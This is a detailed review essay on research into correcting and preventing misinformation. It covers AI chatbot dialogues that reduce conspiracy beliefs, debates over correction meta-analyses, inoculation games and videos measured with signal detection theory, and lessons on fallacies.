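A second experiment, with 903 participants and a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation is necessary to lower belief. The full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, and an unrelated chat, used as the control, lowered it by 1.4. A single message tailored to the participant's theory and reasons lowered it by 11.8 points, about 79% of the dialogue's effect after subtracting the control group's drop from both. The plausible range for that share is wide, from 58% to just over 100%. The back-and-forth may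 add something, but a single tailored message seems to produce most of the effect.

Across three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds somewhat more, but those with below-average trust still moved by 10.7 points. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found a similar fall in belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. A separate European team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots lower belief in health conspiracies even when people know they are talking to an AI. If belief falls whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human, a well-informed person might do as well as the AI, but few people could match its knowledge of whatever theory a stranger names.

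An analysis of the AI's messages supports the same conclusion. Costello and colleagues had a model rate the AI's first message in each conversation on sixteen persuasive strategies, then grouped the strategies into five categories. Belief fell by almost 5 points more for each standard deviation increase in facts and rebuttal, and by about 3 more for each standard deviation increase in sources and expert opinion. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had no reliable relation to belief change. Participants who changed their minds mostly named facts and logic when the researchers asked why.

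This analysis is correlational, and the No Facts version removed several things together, including sources, precision and the reply to the person's own argument, so the experiment can't identify which of them matters most. The review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* suggests that it may matter whether a correction fills the gap it creates. People build a mental account of how an event happened, and when a correction only removes a piece of it, many prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one. For example, explaining to someone who believes in the waving flag why the flag stuck out is more useful than telling them that the photograph proves nothing.

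If specific, relevant-looking evidence persuades people, it can also persuade them of falsehoods, as happened when researchers told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories. The case for answering claims with evidence rests on how people respond to arguments, and it does not guarantee that the arguments they meet will be good.

### Why other interventions did so much worse

The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled 273 effects from 56 samples and 27,996 participants. The average effect was small, at 0.16 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, which is almost the same as Cohen's *d*). The 2024 experiments reported effects of 1.15 and 0.79.

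The gap is smaller than it looks. Costello's team included only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, so the first ratings were bunched in the top half of the scale, and dividing an effect by a narrow spread makes it look larger. In the baseline version of *Just the Facts*, the fall of 10.9 points is 0.70 standard deviations using the spread of ratings before the conversation, but only 0.44 using the wider spread afterwards. Many earlier studies also tested arguments against a theory on randomly chosen people, and those who never believed it had little belief to lose. Still, 0.44 is well above 0.16.

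The meta-analysis itself gives some support to the argument for specific answers. Its results suggest that interventions can have effect sizes above 0.3 if they combine several features, including fact-checking the theory's claims and tailoring the content to particular beliefs. But this compares studies that differ in many other ways, and 82% of the studies were at high risk of bias. The conversation experiments are consistent with this result and are stronger evidence, because they randomly assigned people to get the facts or not.

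In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues have since applied the conversation method to some of the oldest conspiracy theories, which are closely tied to religious and ethnic prejudice. Most of these experiments come from one group of collaborators, so work by outside teams such as Ballot's is especially useful.

### Do corrections of scientific claims work?

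A well-known 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín seemed to undermine this approach. It concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science "were, on average, not successful". The average effect was 0.19, and it fell to 0.11 after they fixed some coding mistakes. Neither differs significantly from zero.

That average can hide a correction's benefit because it combines two opposing effects. Suppose a person's belief in a false claim starts at 30 out of 100, rises to 70 after they read misinformation, and falls to 50 after they read a correction. The correction effect is the 20-point drop from 70 to 50. The persistence effect is the 20 points by which belief still exceeds its starting level. Chan and Albarracín gave the persistence effect a minus sign and pooled the two into what they called the debunking effect. For this person it would be zero, even though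 the correction undid half of the rise in belief.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five they hoped to lose but didn't, and concluding that the diet had failed. He analysed the two effects separately and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the meta-analysis.

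Chan and Albarracin (2025) replied that they had defined their terms and had also reported the correction effect, at 0.39. They take debunking to mean eliminating a belief, not just reducing it. They also had a practical reason for pooling, since only 28% of the experiments measured both effects and the rest measured only one.

That reason seems to me to cut against them

The pooled average depends on how many studies of each kind happen to exist. Simmons pointed out that it leans positive largely because the dataset has more correction effects than persistence effects.

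Their other argument concerns publication bias. The pattern of results suggested that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish failed ones, while researchers who study persistence tend not to publish cases where the misinformation faded. Pooling the two sets of results gave a more symmetrical pattern. But opposite biases cancel out only if they are about equally strong, and the pooled average still combines two different quantities, so it doesn't show whether a correction lowers belief. The bias is good reason to suspect that the true correction effect is smaller than 0.39. Hu, Lu and Yang reran the analysis in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* and reproduced its main results, so the arithmetic is not in doubt.

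The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Chan and Albarracin, replying to Simmons, wrote that readers should not take the average to mean that corrections have no success, only that they "do not fare well against the misinformation". Butler's team accepts that corrections rarely eliminate the effect of misinformation. Both positions fit the conversation experiments, where the average believer ended up less convinced but still on the believing side of the scale.

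The confusion has affected the argument over prebunking. Chan and Albarracin list 52 papers that cite their meta-analysis. In one of these, Hornsey and colleagues prefer inoculating people to debunking individual myths, because they say debunking appears to be relatively ineffective. The meta-analysis does not support that comparison, since it did not test inoculation against correction. A correction effect of 0.39 is also larger than any effect that Roozenbeek's five videos had on people's judgement of which posts to trust. But comparing those effects is unfair to the videos, because researchers test a correction on the claim it answers, while the videos had to help with posts on subjects they never mentioned.

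An earlier meta-analysis from the same group, *Debunking*, found much larger effects of correction, between 1.14 and 1.33. It also found that corrections did less when people had first come up with their own reasons for believing the misinformation. Costello's participants had done this, writing out their evidence before the conversation began, but the AI may have persuaded them anyway because it replied to those reasons. Science corrections also worked better when they were detailed and when the topic was not politically polarised.

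### When facts are scarce

Answering a claim requires knowing what it is and having relevant facts, and there may be few such facts in the days after a shocking event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested the method under these conditions, about a week after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

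Conversation still lowered belief by 7.0 points more than an unrelated debate about cats and dogs in the Trump experiment, and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. That is roughly half the effect of the 2024 conversations about older theories. Other participants read a list of fifteen fact-checked points with citations. Conversation lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did, so the list did only about a point better than the unrelated debate. Facts seem to do very little when they aren't tailored to a person's reasons, as the evidence view predicts.

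The AI's responses in the Trump experiment fit that view less well. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, and the model relied less on evidence and reasoning than it did in conversations about older theories. Instead, it put more emphasis on how much was still unknown, asked more questions and recommended credible sources more often. In the Kirk experiment, where more was known, it argued much as it did about older theories. So when evidence is missing, advice to wait for it may account for part of the effect. The researchers also suggest that beliefs only a few days old were not yet firmly held.

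Models can also be wrong about recent events. In 34 of the conversations in the Kirk study, the model told participants that nobody had murdered Kirk, presumably because its training data ended before his death.

People also have to be willing to talk to the chatbot, and the experiments paid them to take part. Costello's team doubts that many entrenched believers would seek out a chatbot to argue with, and suggests putting tailored answers where people already look, such as in search results about a conspiracy theory. Inoculation videos that run as advertisements avoid this problem.

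### Correction and prevention

The larger gap in the evidence is that nearly all these experiments recruited people who already held a belief and measured how far it fell, so they did not test whether evidence can prevent a belief from forming.

Some results hint that the conversations do a little of this. In the first 2024 experiment, participants also rated their belief in fifteen well-known conspiracy theories. Average belief fell by about 3 points after a conversation about a single theory, while it rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Most of the fall remained two months later. But people had already heard of many of these theories, so the drop could reflect a more sceptical mood or a correction of old beliefs.

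The follow-ups to the assassination studies come closer to a test, because they covered events that happened after the conversation. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman hiding on his property. Among the 270 believers who returned for a second survey, those who had talked with the debunking AI had about half the odds of thinking the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people.

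In the Kirk study's larger, preregistered follow-up, researchers asked 872 returning believers about a mass shooting and arson attack at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. Those who had talked with the debunking AI were no less likely to suspect a conspiracy there. Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for who had come back. The researchers call the evidence for carry-over suggestive, which seems right for the two studies together. Neither study can show whether people had become better at judging evidence.

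The same facts could also go into a claim-based inoculation, which LLMs can now draft quickly. The conversation experiments provide little evidence of how well that would work, because the researchers never showed participants a new argument for the theory they had just discussed, whereas McGuire followed a defence with an attack.

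## Whether people become more discerning or only more distrustful

People who have just learned to look for manipulation may start to see it in honest reporting too. Sceptics suspect that this distrust explains much of the evidence for prebunking, and that it could do more harm than the false beliefs it prevents.

### What extra distrust costs

The sceptics start from Pfänder and Altay's finding that people already judge news fairly well and err towards doubt. In the studies they pooled, 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated true stories as more accurate than false ones in 298 of 303 comparisons, by an average of 1.12 standard deviations. The lean towards doubt was smaller, at 0.32 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from getting people to accept true news than to reject false news.

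Participants clearly tended to doubt stories that favoured the other political side, but showed no significant bias towards believing or doubting stories that suited their own politics. They told true from false about equally well in both cases. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, call this preference for information that fits one's views myside bias, and treat it as separate from both discernment and the general tendency to believe. If a lesson made people doubt only the other side's stories, an average over all stories would not reveal this.

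Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, argue that most people see more true news than false, so an intervention that makes them sceptical of both would probably do more harm than good if millions of people took part.

For example, suppose a reader trusts 95% of reliable stories and 60% of misleading ones before a prebunking lesson, and 85% and 36% afterward. The table shows the effect over 1,000 stories, depending on how many are misleading.

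| Misleading stories per 1,000 | Reliable stories the reader stops trusting | Misleading stories the reader stops trusting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 12 |
| 200 | 80 | 48 |
| 300 | 70 | 72 |
| 500 | 50 | 120 |

If every mistake counts the same, the lesson helps only when more than about 29% of the stories are misleading. Experiments usually use a higher share. Seabrooke's team, for example, showed participants sets of six fake headlines and two true ones. A lesson that does well in such a test could still lead ordinary newspaper readers to make more mistakes if fewer of the stories they read are misleading. Whether an AI adviser that flags some honest messages helps also depends on the share of messages that are misleading.

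Some mistakes do more harm than others. With 50 misleading stories per 1,000, the lesson would do as much good as harm if believing a misleading story did about eight times as much damage as doubting a reliable one. Believing a false claim sometimes does that much damage. Seabrooke and colleagues mention a surge of poisonings in Iran early in the COVID-19 pandemic, linked to the false belief that drinking alcohol disinfectant could prevent or treat the virus. But Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think that rejecting sound evidence for vaccines does more harm than believing that 5G towers cause COVID-19.

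The argument also depends on what counts as misleading. It is strongest for stories that fact-checkers would rate false, which are a small part of most people's reading. Misleading arguments also include accurate headlines that lead readers to a wrong conclusion, such as the one about the doctor who died after a vaccination, so they probably make up a larger share of that reading. For someone who reads mostly partisan or conspiratorial sites, the share could be well above 29%.

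### Measuring discernment apart from distrust

Researchers use signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators in the Second World War, to separate discernment from response bias. An operator who reports every blip as a plane never misses one but raises many false alarms, while an operator who reports almost nothing raises few false alarms but misses many planes. These habits are response biases, and they don't show the operator's discernment, which is how well they can tell a plane from static.

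Signal detection theory assumes that each news story gives a reader some impression of how true it is. True stories seem truer on average, but some false stories seem truer than some true ones. The reader trusts every story whose apparent truth is above a certain cut-off. Discernment is how much truer the average true story seems than the average false one, and response bias is the position of the cut-off.

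Let H be the share of true items that a person judges reliable, and F the share of false items that the person judges reliable. Then discernment (d′, pronounced "d-prime") and response bias (c) are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.645. A higher d′ means better discernment, and a higher c means the person doubts everything more.

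The reader in the invented example first accepted 95% of reliable stories and 60% of misleading ones. The z-values are about 1.645 and 0.253, so d′ was 1.645 − 0.253, or 1.39, and c was −0.95. After the lesson, the shares were 85% and 36%, with z-values of about 1.036 and −0.358. So d′ was still about 1.39, while c had risen to −0.34. The reader had become no better at telling reliable stories from misleading ones and had only raised the cut-off for accepting a story.

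A researcher who subtracted the percentage of misleading stories trusted from the percentage of reliable ones trusted would have reached a different conclusion, because the difference grew from 35 points to 49. The reader's cut-off was very low at first, so raising it made the reader stop trusting many misleading stories but few reliable ones. If the cut-off kept rising, the difference would peak at about 51 points, with the reader trusting 76% of reliable stories and 24% of misleading ones, and then shrink. The simple difference therefore makes an intervention look best when people start out trusting nearly all the true items in the test.

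A weakness of d′ is that it assumes impressions of true and false stories follow bell curves of equal width. When people rate stories on a scale, researchers can avoid this assumption by treating each point on the scale in turn as the cut-off and plotting H against F. The area under the resulting receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, is roughly the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true story above a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment. For the reader above, assuming bell curves, it would be about 0.84 both before and after the lesson.

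### What the inoculation games changed

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied ROC curves to earlier studies of inoculation games. Of the 41 papers they considered, five had usable ratings of both true and false items. Four were about *Bad News*, and one was about *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 with a similar design. Most of the original analyses compared average ratings. One paper did not report its ratings of true news, and another left them out of its main analysis.

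They measured response bias with an index that runs from −1 (a strong tendency to call everything true) to +1 (a strong tendency to call everything false). For a single cut-off, it is:

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

The table gives their results for four experiments with a control group, which played *Tetris* or no game. The number of people in each group is in brackets.

| Experiment | Group | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
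|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2020 | Game (96) | .73 | .75 | .07 | .24 |
| | Control (102) | .70 | .71 | .03 | .07 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, first experiment | Game (58) | .88 | .88 | −.16 | .14 |
| | Control (60) | .87 | .86 | −.21 | −.14 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, second experiment | Game (54) | .74 | .77 | .05 | .20 |
| | Control (56) | .71 | .71 | −.01 | .03 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 | Game (151) | .86 | .89 | .05 | .21 |
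| | Control (235) | .84 | .86 | .08 | .11 |

Bias towards distrust rose by .15 to .30 among people who played an inoculation game, and by no more than .07 in the control groups. Discernment barely changed. It rose significantly among *Go Viral!* players, but also in that experiment's control group, probably because the headlines in the later test were easier to judge.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games do not improve discernment, which is a little stronger than their figures allow. In all four experiments, discernment changed more favourably in the game group than in the control group, by .01 to .03. Bayes factors, which compare the evidence for a change with the evidence for none, favoured no change in the *Bad News* experiments. But groups of 54 to 151 people are too small to detect a gain of one or two hundredths. The games may well help people rank a true item above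 a false one in one or two more cases out of a hundred, while increasing general doubt by much more.

The survey inside *Bad News* shows how the choice of test items can make a game look more effective than it is. Among 13,564 players, AUC rose from .88 to .91. However, the two true items were widely reported world events, which players already rated close to the top of the scale before the game, while the researchers had written the three false items. After the game, players trusted the false items less and the true ones almost as much as before, as one would expect if they had merely raised a low cut-off for trusting any item.

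In a study by Iyengar and colleagues, 1,002 Indian participants were clearly better at telling true Indian headlines from false ones after playing *Bad News*, with an effect of 0.45 standard deviations in the ROC analysis. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and the other set afterwards, so the improvement may have occurred because the second set was easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants, about half of whom saw the sets in reverse order, and found no significant change in discernment or bias. Average AUC was .73 before the game and .72 after it.

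Their study had no control group and was designed to detect effects of 0.30 or more, so it can't rule out a small gain. It does suggest that the original result came from the order of the headlines, although participants who saw the headline sets in the original order did not improve either.

Seabrooke's team also mention a study in which 516 Swedish school students did better after playing *Bad News*, with AUC rising from .87 to .91. They dismiss the effect as negligible because its reported size was 0.06 standard deviations. That figure looks too small, because the result was highly significant, which an effect of 0.06 would not normally be with 516 students. A smaller rise in AUC in the original *Bad News* survey also gave a larger effect size, 0.17. The Swedish result deserves more weight than they give it, although that study also had no control group.

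### Larger analyses that disagree

Many of the larger reviews cannot show whether people become more discerning or only more distrustful, because most of the studies they pooled did not measure discernment. Of the 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 31 measured how credible people found misinformation, but only 12 reported how well people told it from real information, and 8 reported how well they distinguished the two when deciding what to share. The meta-analysis concluded that inoculation improves discernment. However, Seabrooke and colleagues note that its results for real news were largely negative in the studies that also appear in the reanalysis of the games, which is consistent with people becoming more distrustful in general. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) have since criticised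 the meta-analysis's methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combined 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but its two outcomes were how credible people found misleading content and how likely they were to share it. Both would fall if people became more suspicious of everything, so even a sample this large cannot show whether people became more discerning or only more distrustful.

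Some of the leading inoculation researchers, including Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, used their critics' own method to respond to them. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), they reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discernment without increasing response bias. On this evidence, the critics' worry about inoculation is mistaken.

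*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reached the opposite conclusion. This network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments through the control groups they share, used the individual answers of 30,530 participants in 30 experiments. Inoculated people were no better at telling true from false (d′ changed by 0.002, with a plausible range from −0.127 to 0.144). They were somewhat more inclined to call items false, whether or not they were (c rose by 0.104, with a range from 0.008 to 0.212).

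A rise of 0.104 in c is small. Someone who trusted 75% of true stories and 25% of false ones would afterwards trust about 72% and 22%. Out of 1,000 stories, 50 of them false, that person would stop trusting about 32 true stories and one or two false ones. If all mistakes count equally, even this small effect would do an ordinary reader more harm than good.

Media literacy training followed a similar pattern in the network analysis, raising c by 0.106 and d′ by 0.078, though the range for d′ just included zero. Paying people for correct answers raised d′ by 0.199, more than any kind of training, without making them more distrustful. If payment alone improves discernment, some mistakes come from a lack of effort rather than a lack of skill, which would limit how much any lesson can help.

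### Why they disagree

The two analyses have very different amounts of evidence about inoculation. The network analysis had 30,530 participants, but that total includes control groups and people who received other treatments. According to the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, only 729 people in the main analysis received inoculation, and 2,711 in an extended analysis that included tests at other times. Another 1,466 people in the extended analysis received inoculation with feedback. The estimate for inoculation is therefore uncertain. At the upper end of its range for d′, people would trust about two more true stories and two fewer false ones in every hundred, which is close to the small gains in the table of games.

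The way the network analysis handled rating scales also affected inoculation more than other treatments. To calculate d′, the team had to sort every rating into "true" or "false". On scales with an odd number of points, they counted the middle rating as missing, and they excluded participants with missing values. They lost 27.68% of participants overall. The main studies of *Bad News* and of the inoculation videos used seven-point scales. When the team kept only studies with an even number of points, no inoculated participants were left, so they could not check whether the procedure changed the result for inoculation.

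Sorting ratings this way discards information. A participant who rates a true story 7 and a false one 5 has told them apart, but both ratings count as "true". A participant whose rating of a true story falls from 5 to 4 after a lesson may be dropped from the data, even though the analysis was meant to detect that kind of distrust. It is hard to tell whether the sorting made inoculation look better or worse.

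Whether people become more discerning probably depends most on the choice of test items. In the Cambridge group's video experiments, the two versions of each post differed almost only in whether they used a manipulation technique, so someone who had just learned to recognise it had a good chance of improving. With ordinary headlines, a false story may use none of the techniques in the lesson, and a true story may use several. For example, Seabrooke and colleagues cite research that found highly polarised coverage of COVID-19 in reputable newspapers, and *Bad News* teaches people to suspect polarisation.

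So a lesson could improve discernment on matched posts but not on headlines, or the reverse. Matched posts test resistance to misleading arguments more directly than headlines do, but they make the task easier than it is in real life, where manipulative and honest writing differ in many ways at once and often share techniques.

The researchers who design the inoculations also ran the experiments that Simchon's team pooled. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter essay on the dispute, Stafford praises the analysis for its open data and preregistration but worries that the experiments may share a flaw. For example, if all 33 used misinformation with clear but unrealistic signs of falsehood, pooling them would not correct the error. The worry also applies to the critics, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, since the five papers they reanalysed came mostly from the same group.

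The experiments by Hoes and colleagues did not test inoculation, so Stafford is mistaken to cite them as independent evidence that it produces distrust. They bear only on the broader worry that interventions do so. Better independent evidence comes from a study, summarised by Seabrooke's team, in which 353 Canadian undergraduates became more doubtful but no more discerning after playing *Bad News*. However, the independent studies are small and all concern one game.

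A new, independent meta-analysis of individual answers, which uses d′ and c, may eventually help settle this question. Pfänder and Altay (2025) describe it in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, a set of slides from June. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether interventions against misinformation help people discriminate or just make them more sceptical. None of the 13 experiments included by then tested inoculation.

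On current evidence, technique-based inoculation probably produces a small gain in discernment on tests about the techniques, and little or no gain on ordinary true and false headlines. The games have probably also made players somewhat more distrustful. I would not extend that finding to the videos without better evidence, because Simchon's analysis found no such effect for them and they take only about a tenth as long as *Bad News*.

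### Teaching people when to trust

If lessons about manipulation teach people only what to doubt, one remedy is to teach them what to trust as well. *Bad News* gives players little practice in recognising a true story. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) added that practice at the end of the game. Players rated a headline and chose which manipulation technique, if any, it used. They then learned whether the headline was real, whether their rating was right and which technique was present.

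Leder's team tested this in two laboratory experiments, with 191 and 321 participants. A week later, people who had received feedback were better at judging both misinformation and real news than people who had only played the game. In four further studies inside *Bad News* and *Harmony Square*, feedback mainly made players better at recognising real news. These were weaker tests because the researchers could not randomly assign players to a version and instead compared players from different periods.

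The gains in discernment during the games were small. Seabrooke and colleagues report before-and-after changes for three of these studies. In the largest, with 2,558 players, discernment rose by 0.06 standard deviations with feedback and did not change significantly without it. Distrust rose by 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without. In a study of 882 players, discernment rose by 0.19 and players became slightly more trusting. In a study of 419 players, neither measure changed significantly. Seabrooke's team call the improvement in discernment negligible, which is fair for most of these figures. But the smaller rise in distrust with feedback also matters, because distrust is the side effect that Leder and colleagues set out to remove.

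Their main comparison was between the game with and without feedback. It shows what feedback adds to the game, but practice with corrections might work as well without the game. The network analysis has too little evidence to resolve this, since only 57 of its participants received feedback without inoculation.

Another remedy, reminding people to consider whether a claim is true, seems to do little for discernment by itself. In the network analysis, these accuracy prompts changed d′ by 0.044, with a range that included zero, and left bias almost unchanged. But Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, cite 2024 research by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which inoculation against emotionally manipulative language improved discernment only when combined with such a prompt.

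A plausible reason is that a manipulation technique is weak evidence of falsehood. Guo's team used a language model to code the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims and found emotional appeals in about 65% of them. That figure does not show how often reliable stories use emotional appeals. Suppose, hypothetically, that 65% of misleading stories and 50% of reliable ones use them, and that 5% of all stories are misleading. Noticing an emotional appeal should then raise a reader's estimate that a story is misleading from 5% to only about 6.4%. A reader who treats the appeal as proof will reject many honest stories. An accuracy prompt may help by directing the reader's attention back to the claim itself.

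In Guo and colleagues' lesson, participants read about 13 groups of persuasion strategies, including appeals to authority, fear and conspiracy, and learned how common each was and which tended to appear together. They practised on three claims with feedback. One version of the lesson included a warning that using a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false.

The team first tried the lesson on AI models that rated claims as simulated American adults. Without the reminder, the lesson halved the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash's average belief in true claims and in false ones, from 0.88 to 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. Its belief in true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its belief in false claims did not fall. With the reminder, the gap widened to 1.96. GPT-4o-mini improved without the reminder and improved more with it.

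People responded much less. In a preregistered experiment, 749 American adults each rated 20 claims about recent events, 13 of them false and written by AI. Compared with no lesson, the full lesson with the reminder widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not significant. AUC, a secondary measure, rose from 76% to 80%, which was just significant before any correction for multiple comparisons.

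The lesson did not make people cynical, however. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, and any change came from lower belief in false claims. The sceptics' prediction was therefore wrong in this experiment. The reminder can't be the reason, because people who learned the strategies without it trusted true claims just as much.

The lesson helped more with unfamiliar claims, where the gap widened by 0.42 points, with a range from 0.03 to 0.80. On familiar claims the change was close to zero. This would make sense if people rely on the style of a message mainly when they know little about its subject. But participants reported their familiarity after the lesson, so the lesson could have affected their answers. Also, 85% of those who received a strategy lesson finished the study, compared with 92% of those who did not, so the ones who remained may have been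 more motivated.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found a similar pattern for climate policy. Participants who received an "accuracy inoculation" were slightly better than the control group at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations. They judged true statements on either side of the debate about as well as the control group did. The analysis was exploratory and the effect is small, but this is the result supporters of prebunking hope for, since participants believed misleading claims less without losing trust in true ones.

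## Whether spotting a fallacy makes an argument less convincing

A lesson on fallacies protects people only if they name the fallacy, judge the argument weak because of it, and are then less persuaded of its conclusion. Prebunking studies often measure only one of the first two steps.

Someone who reads the climate petition might recognise its 31,000 signatories as fake experts and still find so many signatures somewhat convincing. Another reader might dismiss the petition but remember a week later only that scientists seem to disagree about the climate. Both could pass a test on spotting the technique, even though the petition influenced them.

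### Explaining the technique or stating the fact

Cook and colleagues ran two experiments that measured how much a misleading message changed people's views. The second was the petition experiment described earlier. In the first, most of the 714 American participants read an invented news article in which climate scientists presented evidence for human-caused warming and contrarian scientists then rejected it. The article used false balance, giving both sides equal space although the evidence strongly favours one.

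One group first read how the tobacco industry had staged a debate to confuse the public about how much scientists agreed. A second group first read about studies that found 97% agreement among climate scientists, a third read both texts, and a control group read nothing. The table shows each group's average answers afterwards.

| What participants read | Estimated agreement among scientists (%) | Acceptance of human-caused warming (score) | Estimated human share of climate trends (%) |
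|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9 | 3.40 | 50.7 |
| Article only | 63.5 | 3.25 | 47.0 |
| Technique, then article | 70.0 | 3.46 | 53.2 |
| 97% figure, then article | 86.1 | 3.52 | 53.4 |
| Both, then article | 83.9 | 3.53 | 54.4 |

Explaining the technique cancelled the article's effect on estimates of scientific agreement, though that effect was only about five points and barely significant. People who were told the fact gave estimates 17 points higher than those who had read nothing. Adding the explanation did not raise estimates further.

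This result is not clear evidence that facts work better than explanations of techniques, because the factual text had supplied the answer to the question, as in the 2017 experiment by van der Linden and colleagues. On the other two measures, where neither text supplied the answer, the fact and the explanation did about equally well. The differences on those measures were small, and neither the article nor the texts before it had a significant effect.

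The article also never disputed the 97%. In the 2017 experiment, the petition attacked the consensus directly, and people who had been told about the consensus beforehand lost the benefit unless they had also read an inoculation. Cook's team suggests this difference between the messages as one explanation for the conflicting results. If that is right, stating a fact may be enough when a misleading message ignores it, but when the message attacks the fact, people also need an explanation of how the attack misleads.

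Explaining false balance also lowered trust in contrarian scientists, so participants may have discounted the dissenters without noticing anything wrong with how the article weighed the two sides. Cook's team did not test whether participants could recognise the technique, so the experiment shows how much their views changed but not why.

The petition experiment leaves the same gap. The lesson on fake experts removed the petition's polarising effect on estimates of scientific agreement and on acceptance of human-caused warming. It did not help with participants' estimates of how much humans had contributed to rising temperatures, rising seas and extreme weather. Those estimates averaged 44.7% among people who had read nothing, 40.6% among those who had read the petition alone, and 40.3% among those who had read the lesson and then the petition.

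### What people learn from lessons in reasoning

Hruschka and Appel (2023), in *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, tested whether a skill in spotting fallacies carries over to the news. Their 116 German undergraduates spent about half an hour on one of two online lessons. One taught five informal fallacies, which are arguments that give too little support for their claim, whatever their logical form:

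- the straw man, which distorts an opponent's position to make it easier to attack
- the complex question, which cannot be answered without accepting a hidden assumption
- begging the question, which assumes what it sets out to prove
- false cause, which treats a correlation as proof of causation
- the slippery slope, which predicts a chain of bad consequences without showing that one leads to the next

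The other lesson covered fake news, including why people make it and how to recognise it.

About a week later, students who had studied fallacies were better than the fake news group at spotting and explaining them by 1.07 standard deviations, which is larger than any effect the ninety-second videos had on recognising a technique. But the two groups did about equally well at telling six real news stories from six fake ones. On a scale where 0 means no discernment and 1 means perfect discernment, the fallacy group averaged 0.16 and the fake news group 0.18.

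Hruschka and Appel still see a benefit for the news task. Students who did better on the fallacy task were also better at judging news, with a correlation of 0.37, and a statistical model estimated that the fallacy lesson had improved judgement of news through this skill. The model also estimated that the other lesson had helped in a different way, which would explain the tie. However, students who reason well in general would probably do well on both tasks, and the model cannot separate that from an effect of the lesson. The study also had no group without a lesson, so it cannot show whether either lesson improved judgement of news.

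The students may also have had little chance to use the skill on the news stories. The researchers took the fake stories from fact-checking websites and did not choose them for their fallacies. Recognising a slippery slope does not help a student spot a story that invents an event.

Two studies of shorter treatments used material built around the techniques they taught. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested *Bad Vaxx*, a 15-minute game about four techniques common in vaccine misinformation: emotional storytelling, fake expertise, the idea that natural things are better, and conspiracy theories. The largest of its three experiments, with 1,079 Americans, included 16 headlines that varied in whether they were true, whether they were manipulative and which technique they used.

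Players identified the right technique 53% of the time, compared with 47% in the control group. They did not become significantly more accurate at judging whether headlines were true or manipulative. In a separate task, players rated manipulative posts as more manipulative than the control group did, without becoming more suspicious of other posts. So the evidence that spotting a technique changes how people judge content depends on how the researchers asked the question. The main outcomes did not include players' own views of vaccines.

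In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) found a clearer gap between naming a misleading technique and judging the content that uses it. They showed short videos to nearly 20,000 people aged 45 and over. One video covered decontextualisation (leaving out important context), which the five videos by Roozenbeek's team did not.

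The 50-second version made viewers slightly better, by 0.10 standard deviations, at rating manipulative posts as more manipulative than neutral ones. In France, Germany and Italy, the researchers also tried 20-second versions. These improved viewers' ability to name the techniques, but the short videos on decontextualisation and scapegoating did not significantly change how manipulative viewers found the posts. Twenty seconds seems to be long enough to teach people the name of a technique but too short to change how they judge posts that use it.

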